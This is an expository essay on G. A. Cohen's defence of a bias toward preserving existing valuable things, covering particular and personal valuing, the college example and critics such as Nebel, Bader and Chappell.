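# G. A. Cohen on valuing things for their value and valuing particular things

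## What was Cohen defending, and against whom?

"Rescuing Conservatism: A Defense of Existing Value" is the last philosophical essay that G. A. Cohen (1941–2009) finished. Cohen was a political philosopher at Oxford, known for his work on Marx and his defence of equality. In the essay he argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something more valuable. Most of the discussion since has concerned works of art, buildings and institutions, but the claim also applies to people and ways of life. It therefore raises the question of whether there would be reason to keep humanity if better beings could take its place.

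### A socialist with conservative opinions

Cohen grew up in Montreal in a working-class, pro-Soviet communist family, according to Eaton (2013) in *The Personal, the Political, and the Intellectual*. In 1961 he came to Oxford, where Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas and a critic of Marx, took him on as a student. Cohen lost his faith in Soviet communism during the 1960s but remained a socialist. He held the Chichele chair in social and political theory at All Souls College from 1985 to 2008, according to the publisher's note to his *Finding Oneself in the Other*. His other books include *Karl Marx's Theory of History* and *Why Not Socialism?*

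Cohen was a socialist, but he admitted that for decades he had held "strongly small-c conservative, opinions, on many matters that are not matters of justice" (2013 text, p. 144, quoted in McPherson 2019, *Existential Conservatism*). The small c distinguishes these opinions from large-C Conservatism, the politics of the British Conservative Party and of the Right more generally. He thought large-C Conservatism was committed to conserving injustice, and he continued to oppose it.

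In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when it could be replaced by something of greater value. He finds three attitudes in this conservatism: caring about a valuable thing as the particular thing it is, caring about a thing because of its tie to oneself, and accepting some things as given. His example of the second is a pencil eraser he had used for forty-six years and would have hated to lose.

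Cohen's conservatism differs from the kind that most political theorists have in mind. The tradition that runs from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, rests on doubt about what reformers can know, because society is complicated, plans go wrong, and old institutions may hold wisdom that nobody can put into words. Cohen's case does not depend on ignorance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* points out. His conservative may believe that the new building will be the greatest ever, and that it was right to build it, and still be distraught at the loss of the old one (2013 text, p. 157). Cohen's opponent may therefore be someone whose predictions are all correct.

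Cohen thought the attitude was compatible with his socialism. He cited Marx's idea that revolution was necessary to save the fruits of civilization from capitalism, though he conceded, as Eaton notes, that Marx probably meant productive capacity rather than great works of art. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that markets and state planners both work against the wish to keep particular things. Both look for some general want that a thing satisfies, but people often want that particular thing. Switzer (2023), in *Placed*, goes further and calls the essay an anticapitalist philosophy of valuing.

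### A college dispute and the versions it produced

Somebody proposed that All Souls, an Oxford college with no undergraduates, accept money from outside sources, which prompted Cohen to work out why he wanted the college to stay as it was (Otsuka 2013, *Editor's Preface* to the posthumous collection). By November 2007 a draft was in circulation under the title "A Truth in Conservatism: Rescuing Conservatism from the Conservatives". Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, recommended the draft for discussion at Thanksgiving dinner and wondered why the tabloids had not yet discovered a Marxist who endorsed conservatism.

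In late March 2009 Cohen sent a finished text to the editors of a festschrift, a volume of essays in honour of the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon. At a late stage he had replaced All Souls with a fictional liberal arts college. Others had persuaded him that people would mock him for claiming a duty to preserve All Souls, since he belonged to that elite institution. The change also meant dropping a short section called "Identity and Tradition". Cohen died that year, and the festschrift, *Reasons and Recognition*, appeared in 2011 with the essay at pages 203 to 230.

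Otsuka then restored the references to All Souls for the collection, Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other* (2013), and printed the missing section for the first time. He remarks that in doing so he was preserving a thing of value that might otherwise be lost. The essay is chapter 8, labelled the "All Souls version" in the contents list. A page reference to the essay therefore needs a year: 2007 for the draft, 2011 for the festschrift, or 2013 for the collection (which some reviewers date to 2012).

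The worry about mockery was fair. A commenter on Harry's post had already found it odd that so much praise of the college's independence made no mention of surplus value, given that the college lives on rents. Eaton later observed that a professor with panelled rooms and a light teaching load might well oppose change. Such remarks may explain why Cohen felt as he did, but they have no bearing on whether he was right. The festschrift version argues from an invented college, which suggests that little in the philosophy depends on the real one.

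### The vocabulary

A *bearer of value* is the thing that is valuable, as opposed to the *value* it has. A rose is a bearer, and its beauty is a value that another rose may have just as much of. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares Cohen's view with one that some readers attribute to Plato. In the *Symposium*, Diotima argues that the beauty of one person is the same as the beauty of another, and concludes that the fitting object of love is beauty itself, not beautiful people. On Cohen's view, this is a mistake because we should care about the individual.

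*Instrumental value* is value as a means, and money is the clearest example. Nebel imagines two strangers who each lose a $10 bill and end up with the other's, and neither has anything to regret.

Cohen defines *intrinsic value* as "the value that something has in itself, independently of its consequences" (2013 text, p. 144). The pleasure of a hot bath has intrinsic value even if it leads to nothing else.

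*Final value* is the value a thing has for its own sake, whatever that value rests on. Nebel's example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Its history gives it a value that an identical dress would lack, and that value is not usefulness. Cohen's definition conflates the two ideas, since "in itself" refers to a thing's internal features while "independently of its consequences" allows its history to count. Nebel thinks the wider idea is the one that matters for conservatism, because we seem to have reason to keep the dress too. He therefore restates Cohen's thesis to say that if an existing thing has value that is not merely instrumental, we have reason to preserve it, even when something equal or better could replace it.

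The word "reason" there means a *pro tanto reason*, one that counts but can be outweighed by other reasons. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a reason to go. If your child falls ill, you should stay at home, but the promise is still a reason to go. Cohen's opponents also accept a pro tanto reason to keep a valuable thing, since destroying it would lose its value. But they deny that any reason remains once a replacement has made up for the loss.

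### The view he opposed

Cohen wrote that value-maximizing consequentialism stands in "especially sharp contrast" with his conservatism (2013 text, p. 155). In *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass gives a working definition of this consequentialism as the view that an action is permissible if and only if no alternative open to the agent has consequences with more total value. The definition doesn't specify what has value, and the two best-known forms of the view differ on this.

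Classical utilitarians fill it with happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain. Suppose the rest of a person's life would contain 40 units of happiness. Killing that person painlessly would make room for a new person whose life would contain 50, but the grief and fear it caused would reduce everyone else's happiness by 5. Keeping the first person yields 40 and replacing them yields 45, so the theory requires the replacement. In real life the grief and fear would nearly always be far greater, enough to make replacement yield less happiness, but then only these side effects protect the person. If they are small enough, classical utilitarians are committed to the view that, as Nebel puts it, morality can require us to end one worthwhile life in order to create another.

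G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, writing in the first decade of the twentieth century, held that pleasure is only one good among several, which also include beauty and loving relationships. Their position, called ideal utilitarianism, gives a painting value apart from the enjoyment of the people who look at it, so it can condemn the plain destruction of a painting that nobody sees. But it does not condemn destroying a painting to replace it with a better one. If burning one canvas is the only way to get a somewhat better one, the total of beauty goes up, and Nebel argues that Moore and Rashdall seem committed to burning it. They also seem committed to ending a friendship that stands in the way of a somewhat better friendship.

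Nebel considers a reply on behalf of the ideal utilitarian, who could count virtue among the goods and say that destroying something beautiful is vicious, so that the world ends up worse after all. He doubts that this works, partly because Rashdall located the value of virtue in our motives and thought it could never make a difference to someone deciding what to do. It is also hard to see why a utilitarian should call the exchange vicious if it brings about more good and the agent makes it for that reason.

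Cohen illustrates the disagreement with numbers in the 2007 draft (p. 15), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In one case, something worth five units is added without losing anything of value. In the other, something worth ten is added by destroying something worth five. Both raise the total by five, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them. A conservative is not, because the second destroys a valuable thing. Cohen also distinguishes two senses of conserving value (p. 10). In one sense, I conserve value if I destroy a valuable thing and replace it with another of equal value, much as a physical process conserves energy. Cohen's conservative wants to conserve value in the other sense, by keeping the things that make up the present total, which is different from keeping the total high.

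Cohen objected to the maximizer's view that bearers of value "matter only because of the value that they bear" and are therefore ultimately dispensable. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, cite his observation that theories which do not maximize, and theories with many kinds of value, often assume this too (2011 text, p. 212). For example, someone who thinks we need only make the world good enough could still believe that each good thing in it could be replaced without loss by something else that bears the same value.

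### The limits he set

Cohen accepted that a large enough gain in value can make it right to replace a valuable thing. His conservative declines to replace a valuable thing with a more valuable one only "within limits" (2013 text, p. 156), and Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, accordingly describes the bias as non-absolute. Pugh and colleagues add that on Cohen's view the person who rightly makes the exchange still has something to lament, as a family might when it has an old, blind and suffering dog put down and takes in a puppy. When the gain is smaller, conservatives give up value to keep things that have value, which is why Cohen called conservatism an "expensive taste".

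Justice is a separate exception, which Cohen included when he introduced his opinions. Part of it follows from the thesis itself, because the bias protects valuable things and an unjust arrangement is not valuable merely because it exists. Cohen also put justice first in the harder cases, where something good depends on injustice, such as a fine institution funded by an unfair share of a country's wealth.

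That may be a bigger concession than it looks. Eaton objects that the essay overlooks how much of the existing world has been shaped by injustice. To house the homeless of New York, the city might have to raise the minimum wage to match its rents, and the neighbourhood restaurant where Eaton is writing would then have to raise its prices or change. If much of what we cherish depends on injustice, as the restaurant's low prices do, justice will often settle the matter before the bias becomes relevant. This narrows Cohen's claim but does not refute it, since there are often several just ways to proceed, and some destroy less than others.

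McPherson sees an outright conflict between Cohen's conservatism and his luck egalitarianism, the view that justice aims to remove the effects of sheer luck on who gets what. McPherson argues that removing these effects is at odds with accepting the given, because talents and circumstances are themselves given, and that a conservative of Cohen's sort should ask only that everyone have enough. The objection does bear on the third attitude, accepting the given, about which Cohen said least. It seems to me much weaker against the wish to keep valuable things, which gives no reason to protect an unequal distribution of income unless someone can show that the distribution is itself valuable.

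Cohen also declined to say how much weight the bias carries. In a passage of the draft (pp. 4–5) that Harry quotes, he says that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about the proportions. Harry disagrees, because he thinks how much one value counts against another is itself a philosophical question, and one that people need answered when they act. In the comments, the philosopher Thomas Hurka separates two claims that Cohen had treated as one. Hurka says it is false that philosophers take no interest in how values weigh against each other, since they have long argued about equality against utility and virtue against pleasure. But he thinks it may well be true that they have no special skill at exact comparisons, which require a judgement of circumstances that philosophical training does not teach.

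Cohen does not say how much weight the bias toward existing value has, and this affects what could count against his thesis. A case in which replacement is clearly right does not refute him, because he allows for such cases. As Sass formulates the dispute, a conservative who opposes the maximizer must hold at least that some existing sources of value ought to be preserved even from replacements of greater value. Any bias above zero is enough for this, provided that a replacement can be better by an arbitrarily small amount. A bias too weak to save a statue from being replaced by a masterpiece would still save it from being replaced by a very slightly better statue. But a bias barely above zero would almost never change a decision about a real building or college, and Cohen clearly wanted something stronger for All Souls.

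## What are the kinds of valuing, and how does the college example separate them?

Two people can both want to keep All Souls College as it is, for almost entirely different reasons. One has dined there for thirty years and would find it hard to do without. The other has never visited, but thinks it a fine institution of a rare kind and would be sorry if it disappeared. Cohen thought that both could be right. In the abstract of the essay, he treats these as two different ways of caring about a thing for more than the amount or type of value it contains.

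### A value and the thing that has it

Pugh and colleagues call the attitude Cohen opposed *valuing value*. Someone who values value cares about how much value there is and of what kind, so an equally beautiful painting would do just as well as the first. They count a change as a loss only if it lowers the total or, if they recognize several kinds of value, if it lowers one kind and gains in the others don't make up for it. Anyone can have this reason to care about a painting, wherever it hangs and whoever owns it.

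In *particular valuing*, a person "values something as the particular valuable thing that it is" (2013 text, p. 148, quoted in McPherson). Cohen says that the particular gets its value "in the first instance" from its intrinsic value, but that we also value the particular itself. The reason for caring is then different from the thing cared about, whereas for a maximizer, value is both. People admire a climber because of her courage, but they admire the climber, not a quantity of courage located in her. Similarly, someone cares about a painting because of its beauty, but they care about the painting itself.

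Cohen also called this *valuing the valuable*, because a worthless thing does not qualify however long it has existed. Pugh and colleagues point out that the thing's value does not depend on anyone's attitude to it or connection with it, so anyone can have a reason to keep it. Nobody could cherish every valuable thing, but it is enough to recognize that the thing is worth cherishing and to count this against destroying it if the occasion arises. Someone who values a thing in this way counts the end of that particular thing as a loss, even when something better replaces it and the total value rises.

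### Caring about what is one's own

In *personal valuing*, the reason for caring about a thing is its "special relation" to the person who cares (2013 text, p. 148). The thing may have no other merit. Cohen's old pencil eraser, for example, was not good in any way a stranger could have noticed. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, imagines offering him a different eraser with a tiny illustration that gives it slight aesthetic value. Cohen would still have had a reason to keep the old one. Personal valuing is therefore also a reason to refuse an exchange for something better, although it does not start from any value in the thing.

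Cohen says little about what the special relation consists in. Pugh and colleagues think it is usually a shared history, which would explain why an exact duplicate of the eraser could not replace it, since the duplicate was not on the desk for all those years. Cohen says we have such attachments "because we need to belong to something", and so we need some things to belong to us (2013 text, p. 168). McPherson gives the example of a growing family that may have to move. The new house may be better in many respects, but if the old one was a home, the family will leave it mournfully.

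The reason to preserve the thing belongs to the person or group with a tie to it. Other people have only an indirect reason, because burning Cohen's eraser would hurt Cohen. If he had stopped caring about it, a stranger's only reason to spare it would have been that it was his property. The loss also falls on the person or group with the tie.

Cohen also calls personal valuing *valuing the valued*. Being valued is different from being valuable, since people can value a thing that isn't valuable, like the eraser, and nobody may value a thing that is, like a good poem left in a drawer after its author has died.

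This difference makes one attitude harder for a maximizer to accommodate than the other. A maximizer can easily account for the eraser, since people are unhappy when they lose things they love, and unhappiness counts. It is harder to account for a loss when something better has replaced a good thing and nobody minds. Someone who values the good thing as a particular thinks there is a loss even then. This is the more contentious claim, and, as Bader notes, the essay is mostly about it.

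### The professor's two answers

In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, which came after their study of Cohen's conservatism, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu set out the college example from the festschrift version. The founders of the college meant it to provide excellent undergraduate education, and it has no doctoral programme. (All Souls is nearly the reverse, since it has no undergraduates.) Some new professors want to admit doctoral students. They say that doctoral students would improve the undergraduate education, so the college would keep its purpose and serve it better.

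Cohen has made the proposal hard to resist, because the new professors don't want to sacrifice teaching to research. If they did, an opponent could remind them what the college was for. The long-standing professor who opposes them objects to the change itself, even if the prediction is right and the change works.

The professor begins by saying that the benefits of the change are not all that matters. The members may also think about "our identity", as the professor calls it, and are entitled to give weight to their desire to preserve it. In the professor's view, it is part of this identity that the college caters only to undergraduates. The professor then adds that the identity is worth preserving not only because many members want to preserve it, but also because the college "is a valuable social creation". (The paper cites these words to page 5, although the festschrift chapter begins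 at page 203, so the number may come from a manuscript.)

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu read the appeal to the members' wishes as personal valuing and the appeal to the college's worth as particular valuing. Suppose that a rich donor with no connection to the college is deciding whether to pay for the doctoral programme. If the donor hears that the members would hate to see their college change, that is a reason to hesitate, but only the ordinary reason we have to consider other people's wishes. The donor could deal with it by waiting until those members retire. If the donor hears that the college is a valuable social creation, and believes it, the reason to hesitate does not depend on the members' feelings. Even if the members voted unanimously for doctoral students, the donor would still have that reason, and might think the members were about to make a mistake with their own college.

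The personal reason can also exist without the particular one. If the college is dull, with teaching no better than anywhere else and nothing distinctive about it, professors who are devoted to it still have their personal reason to keep it as it is. The donor has no reason of the particular kind, because there is no valuable thing to lose.

This sorting doesn't quite fit what the professor says. Cohen defines personal valuing by a relation, whereas the professor appeals to a desire, and people can have either without the other. Someone may belong to a college for decades without caring what becomes of it, and a stranger who has read a novel set there may long for it to stay as it is. Presumably the members' desire is legitimate because their relation to the college gives them a say in what "we" are, which the stranger lacks. The argument needs this claim, but the professor does not spell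 it out.

It is also unclear who "we" are. The new professors are members too, so if membership is the relation that matters, they have the same personal reason as their older colleague and are overlooking it. If shared history matters instead, as Pugh and colleagues suggest, the newcomers hardly have one yet, and appealing to "our identity" gives them little reason to change their minds. The claim that the college is a valuable social creation avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on having a history with the college.

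### Remaining what it is

The professor's case, on either ground, holds only if the college would lose its identity by admitting doctoral students. If they would just add some seminars and fill some empty rooms, there would be no loss to regret. The case therefore depends heavily on what Cohen means by "identity".

Cohen uses "identity" in what he calls a "vaguer but very important socio-cultural sense" (2011 text, endnote 6, quoted in Pugh and colleagues). He does not define it further, but he seems to mean something like an institution's character, including what it is for, whom it serves, and how its members live and work. Philosophers often use the word instead for the relation that makes something one and the same thing over time. The college would not be in danger of losing its identity in that sense, since it would keep its charter, buildings and bank account, but it could still lose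 its character. Quigley discusses a case of Nebel's in which All Souls changes radically and becomes, among other things, a Christian rock record label. The label might still legally be All Souls, but Cohen would surely have said that the college had gone.

So the bias against replacing a valuable thing must also cover transforming it into something else. Otherwise it would not apply to the college, since nobody proposes to demolish it.

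Cohen's view allows the college to change. He wanted All Souls to remain "what (but not therefore exactly *as*) it is" (2013 text, p. 169, quoted in Pugh and colleagues). This means preserving whatever makes it that college and not some other sort of place, without preserving every detail, down to the lamps. Pugh and colleagues observe that acquiring plumbing and electricity did not threaten All Souls' identity, but turning the chapel into a gym would. They expect many borderline cases.

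The professors could disagree about whether admitting doctoral students would change the college's identity. The long-standing professor believes that serving only undergraduates is part of what the college is. The new professors could answer that the college is a place of excellent undergraduate teaching that merely hasn't had doctoral students so far. Both descriptions fit the college's history. If the new professors are right, someone who valued the college as the particular thing it is could vote for their proposal without disloyalty. The distinction between a valuable thing and its value cannot settle which description is correct. The example separates personal from particular valuing quite well, but whether either counts against the proposal depends on a further judgement about the college. Because Cohen uses "identity" in a vague sense, he leaves that judgement to the people arguing.

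### Cases with only one kind of reason

Other examples avoid the difficulty about identity. One, from *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, is a musician who keeps the old and damaged instrument on which she learned to play. She could replace it, and it need not have any intrinsic value. She keeps it because of what it has been in her life, and other people have reason to care about it only for her sake.

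Pugh and colleagues give the example of a bride who keeps her wedding dress. The dress may be beautiful, but the main reason for keeping it is that it was at the wedding, as a finer and more expensive dress would not have been. They also consider a rival explanation, that other people should leave the dress alone simply because it belongs to her. They answer that prominent theories of property rights rest on self-ownership, the principle that people own themselves, and that Cohen objected to this principle. That answer is rather weak, because one can believe in ordinary property without believing in self-ownership. A better reply seems to be that ownership has no bearing on whether the bride has a reason to keep the dress. She has as much right to burn it as to keep it, and whether she has a reason to keep it depends on what it means to her.

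St Paul's Cathedral is an example of the opposite sort. Someone with no tie to London or the Church of England may think there is a reason not to alter the cathedral, even if the alteration would certainly make it more beautiful. This person would lose nothing personally but still thinks something would be lost. But St Paul's has many admirers, and concern for them could be influencing this judgement. A cleaner test would be a fine chapel, unseen by any living person, in an empty valley. Suppose a traveller finds it and could use its stones to build a slightly finer one. Anyone who thinks the traveller has some reason to leave it standing, apart from the trouble of rebuilding, must be relying on particular valuing alone.

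We usually have both particular and personal reasons to value the people we love. McPherson illustrates particular valuing with a sweetheart or a friend, whom we would not exchange for someone with better qualities, and then lists friends again among the objects of personal valuing. Both classifications are correct, since a friend is a valuable person and is also *my* friend. But this overlap makes friendship a poor test of whether particular valuing exists. I might refuse to exchange a friend for someone wittier entirely because of our friendship, and then my refusal would not be evidence of how I should treat a painting or a stranger.

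History can also make personal and particular valuing hard to tell apart. The bride's dress has a past that matters to her, while the past of Princess Diana's dress, if it matters at all, gives everyone a reason to keep it. Yet Pugh and colleagues class the heritage of Michelangelo's *David* as a source of personal value, on the ground that we all have a relation to it through the history of human art. If "we" can include everyone, personal valuing may give every human being a reason, and we can no longer identify it by asking whether outsiders have the reason too. It is safer to ask what the reason depends on. A personal reason disappears when nobody has the relation any more, whereas a particular reason would survive in the empty valley. This difference matters for Cohen's brief remarks about human beings, because one of his grounds for keeping them is that "they are us".

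### Accepting the given

Cohen's third conservative attitude differs in kind from the other two. He writes that "some things must be accepted as given" and that not everything should "be shaped to our aims and requirements" (2013 text, p. 149, quoted in McPherson). He calls the attitude of universal mastery repugnant and, at the limit, insane. He says little more about it because he considers the subject "too deep to explore here" (p. 152).

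A thing does not have to be valuable or one's own for this attitude to apply to it. Cohen says that we need some things to be given whether or not they have value for any other reason (2011 text, p. 207). Someone with this attitude objects to control, which does not always involve replacing anything. Cohen cites Michael Sandel's book against genetic engineering, in which Sandel argues that parents should appreciate their children as gifts and not regard them as products of their will. If a couple selects every trait of a child before conception, they do not replace an existing child, so there is no particular child yet to protect or to have a tie to. Someone who believes in accepting the given can still object.

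Accepting the given is also much less specific than particular valuing. Particular valuing gives a reason to keep *this* painting, while accepting the given, as Cohen describes it, requires us to leave *some* things alone, and he does not say which. A reformer might accept the weather and the shortness of life and still redesign the whole college. To use this idea against the doctoral programme, the long-standing professor would have to explain why the college's admissions policy is among the things we should accept as given.

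McPherson and Quigley have both tried to develop what Cohen left undeveloped, and both make accepting the given more central than he did. McPherson regards it as the basis of the other two attitudes, since the things we value and the things we have a tie to are both part of the given world. He defends Cohen's strong language by arguing that if nothing limits our wills and everything is there for the taking, choice loses its importance and we have no reason to want one thing more than another. Cohen had quoted the philosopher David Wiggins to make a similar point. This may be a good argument against someone who thinks that nothing matters beyond what they happen to want, but Cohen's main opponent is the maximizer, who believes that everyone is required to maximize value whether they want to or not, and that this may require giving up a good college for a better one.

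Quigley takes the idea in what he calls "a rather plain way". People who are always trying to improve what they have may be less happy than people who are content with it, even if most of the improvements succeed. An obvious example is someone who is ready at any moment to leave a spouse for a similar but slightly better one. Quigley adds that this reason has to stay in the background. If I turn down an improvement because I have calculated that contentment will make me happier, I have made the comparison anyway, and much of the benefit lay in not making it. This is easier to believe than McPherson's argument. But Quigley acknowledges that a sophisticated maximizer could accept it too, so it would not by itself give Cohen the disagreement he wanted. The word "repugnant" also suggests that Cohen was objecting to more than unhappiness.

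Cohen links the three attitudes through an idea he takes from Hegel, who held that spirit becomes free when the subject finds itself in its own object. Cohen sets freedom aside and says, in a passage that Otsuka quotes in the *Editor’s Preface*, that in accepting the given, valuing the valuable and valuing the valued, "the subject is ...". He sees some connection with Jesus in the garden of Gethsemane, who asks God to spare him and then accepts God's will, but he does not develop it.

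### "Existing" does not mean "existing now"

Although the essay's subtitle is "A Defense of Existing Value", Cohen thought that "future existents, and not just present ones" can be objects of the same abuse and the same respect (2013 text, p. 166, quoted in Bader). Bader explains that the bias favours things that exist independently of the choice at hand, meaning things that exist, at some time or other, on every option open to the people deciding. The present college meets this condition because it has already existed, whichever way the vote goes. A college with doctoral students exists only if the new professors win, so the bias favours the present college over the reformed one.

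Suppose also that another good college is certain to open across town next year, whatever the professors decide. It passes the test even though it does not exist yet. If the professors could do something today that would ruin it in fifty years, they would have the same sort of reason not to do it as if the college were already there. Quigley argues more generally that conservatism ought to favour protecting, in advance, a valuable thing that will soon exist and would otherwise perish when it was very old, and that a bias towards present things alone could not explain why.

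The bias favors existing things over those that have ceased to exist. If the new professors win, then after ten years the existing college is the one with doctoral students, and if it is valuable, the bias protects it against anyone who wants the old college back. Quigley reports that Cohen accepted this consequence and thought it a shortcoming (2011 text, p. 214). Cohen tried to address it by appealing to personal value, and a retired professor might well have a personal reason to want the old college back, but the donor would not.

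Bader raises a difficulty for the idea of independent existence. Suppose a good building will come down whatever anyone does, and an equally good one is certain to replace it. Both exist in Cohen's sense, since neither depends on anyone's choice. The bias favours them equally, so Bader concludes that, as far as particular value is concerned, the replacement gives no ground for regret. Now suppose the old building is certain to go, but we can choose which of two designs will replace it. Neither new building exists independently of our choice, though it is certain that one of them will be built. If regret was out of place in the first case, it is hard to see why it would be appropriate in the second. But then it matters only that some building will fill the site, and this is the indifference to particular things that Cohen set out to oppose.

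The argument depends on its first step, that the certain arrival of one building removes the regret for the other. Someone who values each building as the particular thing it is need not accept this. If the old building is bound to go, nobody has done wrong in letting it go, but something may still have been lost. Bader's step is natural if particular value is an amount, so that a gain in one building can make up for a loss in another. He reads Cohen that way, but the reading is disputable.

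Bader raises another case that is harder to answer. Suppose the old building will certainly be replaced by a particular new one, but we can decide when. Cherishing the old building might mean delaying its replacement as long as possible. But the new one is also certain to exist, and each year of delay takes a year from its existence. Bader thinks it unclear what Cohen would say. Cohen was not satisfied with this part of the essay, and wrote that in a reworking the emphasis on valuable things "that now exist would be relaxed" (2011 text, p. 220, quoted in Quigley).

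Side by side, the attitudes compare as follows.

| Attitude | What one cares about | Must it have intrinsic value? | Who has the reason | What counts as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing value | The amount and kind of value | Yes, but any bearer of it will do | Anyone | Less value overall |
| Particular valuing (valuing the valuable) | A valuable thing, as the thing it is | Yes | Anyone, including outsiders | The end of that thing, even if something better replaces it |
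| Personal valuing (valuing the valued) | A thing with a special relation to oneself or one's group | No | Those who stand in the relation | The end of that thing, for those who stand in the relation |
| Accepting the given | Leaving some things as they come | No | Anyone | Bringing everything under our control |

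## Why would replacing a statue with a better one mistreat it?

Suppose someone happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to make a somewhat better one. Cohen thought this person mistreats the first statue by acting as if it had "the merely instrumental value of being a vessel of aesthetic value" (2013 text, p. 153, quoted in Nebel). The accusation is strange, because the statue has no feelings and the world now contains more beauty than before. If the person has done something wrong, it must be because a statue calls for a kind of regard that this person did not give it.

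In the draft, Cohen used paintings to explain that regard. Someone who happily replaces a Tintoretto with a slightly better Picasso does not cherish the Tintoretto. Cohen observed that when we acquire a valuable thing, we can properly say that we shall value it until something better comes along, but we cannot say in the same way "I shall cherish this until something better comes along". That statement might turn out to be a correct prediction, but it could not be a decision to cherish the thing. Richard Chappell (2008) treats this passage as a key to Cohen's view in *Cohen-Conservatism revisited*, a post on his philosophy blog.

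The statue ceases to exist, whereas the Tintoretto may only go to another owner. Cohen's complaint covers both cases, but regretting that a painting has changed owners is different from regretting its destruction, and this difference matters for some of the objections.

Neither example depends on the work being old. Cohen says there is a reason not to destroy a picture painted only five minutes ago in order to reuse its pigment for a better one (2011 text, p. 213). Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, finds this controversial but warns against overstating it. The painter may be right to scrape the canvas, since Cohen claims only that there is a reason not to.

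### The argument from cherishing

Chappell had reconstructed the argument of Cohen's draft a few months before that post. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anything that has intrinsic value is worth cherishing.
2. We do not regard a thing as worth cherishing unless we have reason to regret its destruction as such.
3. People who care only about value never have reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing as such.
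4. So it is right to have a bias towards existing bearers of value.

The phrase "as such" is there because maximizers do have regrets. If a fire destroys a painting, a maximizer is sorry about the lost beauty. But if the insurance money pays for a better painting that nobody would otherwise have made, the maximizer has nothing left to regret, while Cohen thinks the loss of the first painting is still regrettable.

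He also thinks the reason for keeping a thing can be stronger than its value alone would justify. Even if a college is worth keeping only if it serves some purpose, he says, the reason to keep it may be stronger than how well it serves that purpose would justify. He claims that we devalue good things if we keep them "only so long as nothing even slightly more valuable comes ..." (2013 text, p. 153, quoted in Sass). On this view, a thing's value makes it eligible for protection but doesn't determine how much protection it gets.

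### Giving up what one cherishes

A commenter on Chappell's post thought that Cohen was wrong about cherishing and that the argument depended entirely on the word "happily". The commenter agreed that nobody cherishes a thing they would give up without regret. But people often give up cherished things for something better, reluctantly and with great regret, and go on cherishing what they gave up. The commenter thought that value pluralism, the view that there are several kinds of value and that one cannot make up for another, already explains the regret. On this view, someone who cheerfully gives up truth for friendship never really valued truth.

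Chappell replied that pluralism does not explain why giving a thing up is harder than passing it up. Someone choosing between two jobs may take the one with better pay over the one that would bring more friends, but giving up an existing friend for money is much harder. A buyer could also happily choose the Picasso over the Tintoretto in advance. The difficulty arises only once one has the Tintoretto, so it cannot lie in the paintings or in the kinds of value they have.

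This is a good reply to the point about pluralism, and it fits Cohen's example, in which both paintings offer beauty. But the phrase "once one has it" raises a problem for Cohen. If the difficulty comes from having the painting, it may be a matter of personal valuing, and a stranger would not face it. The reply also doesn't answer the commenter's other point, that people can cherish a thing and still exchange it. Cohen agrees with this where the gain is large, so his claim has to be about small gains.

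A collector might weep over every painting he gives up, but give one up whenever a dealer offers him a slightly better one. His tears may be sincere, but it would be odd to say that he cherishes his paintings. This suggests that cherishing requires some resistance to exchange as well as regret, as Cohen's argument needs it to. But the more resistance we include in the meaning of "cherish", the less obvious it is that everything with intrinsic value is worth cherishing. A maximizer can say that a fine painting deserves admiration and careful handling until a better one is available, and that cherishing it in Cohen's sense would be a mistake.

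### Vessels

Others before Cohen had compared bearers of value to containers. Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, wrote in *Practical Ethics* that on one form of utilitarianism, it is as if sentient beings were receptacles, and it does not matter if one breaks as long as its contents can go into another without spilling. Chappell's *Value Receptacles* discusses this image at length and tries to show that utilitarians can avoid it.

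It is unclear how the image applies to a statue. An ordinary instrument, such as a chisel, brings about something else, but a statue does not cause its own beauty. Seth Lazar, quoted in *Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018), raises this difficulty about welfare. He argues that total well-being is just everyone's well-being taken together, so someone who values the total for its own sake must also value each person's share for its own sake. If the same is true of art, someone who wants as much beauty as possible already values the statue's beauty for its own sake.

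*Value Receptacles* suggests an answer. Chappell is indifferent between a massage for his left foot and an equally pleasant one for his right, and he concludes that he does not value the two pleasures as separate ends. Each matters to him as a portion of pleasure, in the way that two $10 bills matter as parts of $20. A portion can therefore serve a total by being part of it, without causing it, and not caring which portion you get shows that you value it in this way. On this reading, Cohen's charge is that the happy sculptor mistreats the old statue by valuing it as a portion of the world's beauty.

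But a maximizer does not have to think like this. Chappell imagines Connie, a consequentialist with two poison victims and enough antidote for one. Since total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that this is a deep moral mistake, and cites Cohen in support of the idea that particular individuals have intrinsic value. He thinks Connie goes wrong because she has only one basic desire, for the greatest total welfare. If she instead had a separate desire for the good of each person, she would still maximize, but she would be torn between the two victims, and whichever she saved, she would regret the other's death for that person's sake. By contrast, someone who spends $5 to earn $10 in a purely financial exchange has nothing to regret.

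If this is right, some maximizers can regret a destruction as such, contrary to the premise that people who care only about value never do. A sculptor with a separate concern for each work could destroy the old statue, regret it for the statue's sake, and still think the exchange right because the new statue is slightly better. Cohen could reply that this sculptor no longer cares *only* about value. That seems fair, but it doesn't establish his conclusion, because the sculptor feels the regret without having a bias toward keeping the old statue.

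Regret may not even favour the existing statue. Chappell suggests that we can regret the absence of a possible child whose life would have been valuable in its own right. A sculptor who thought this way about art would regret the absence of the new statue if the old one stayed. There would be something to regret either way, but slightly more if the better statue were the one missing. Chappell leaves open whether we should prefer benefiting existing people to creating happier new ones, but he does not think that respect for people as individuals requires that preference.

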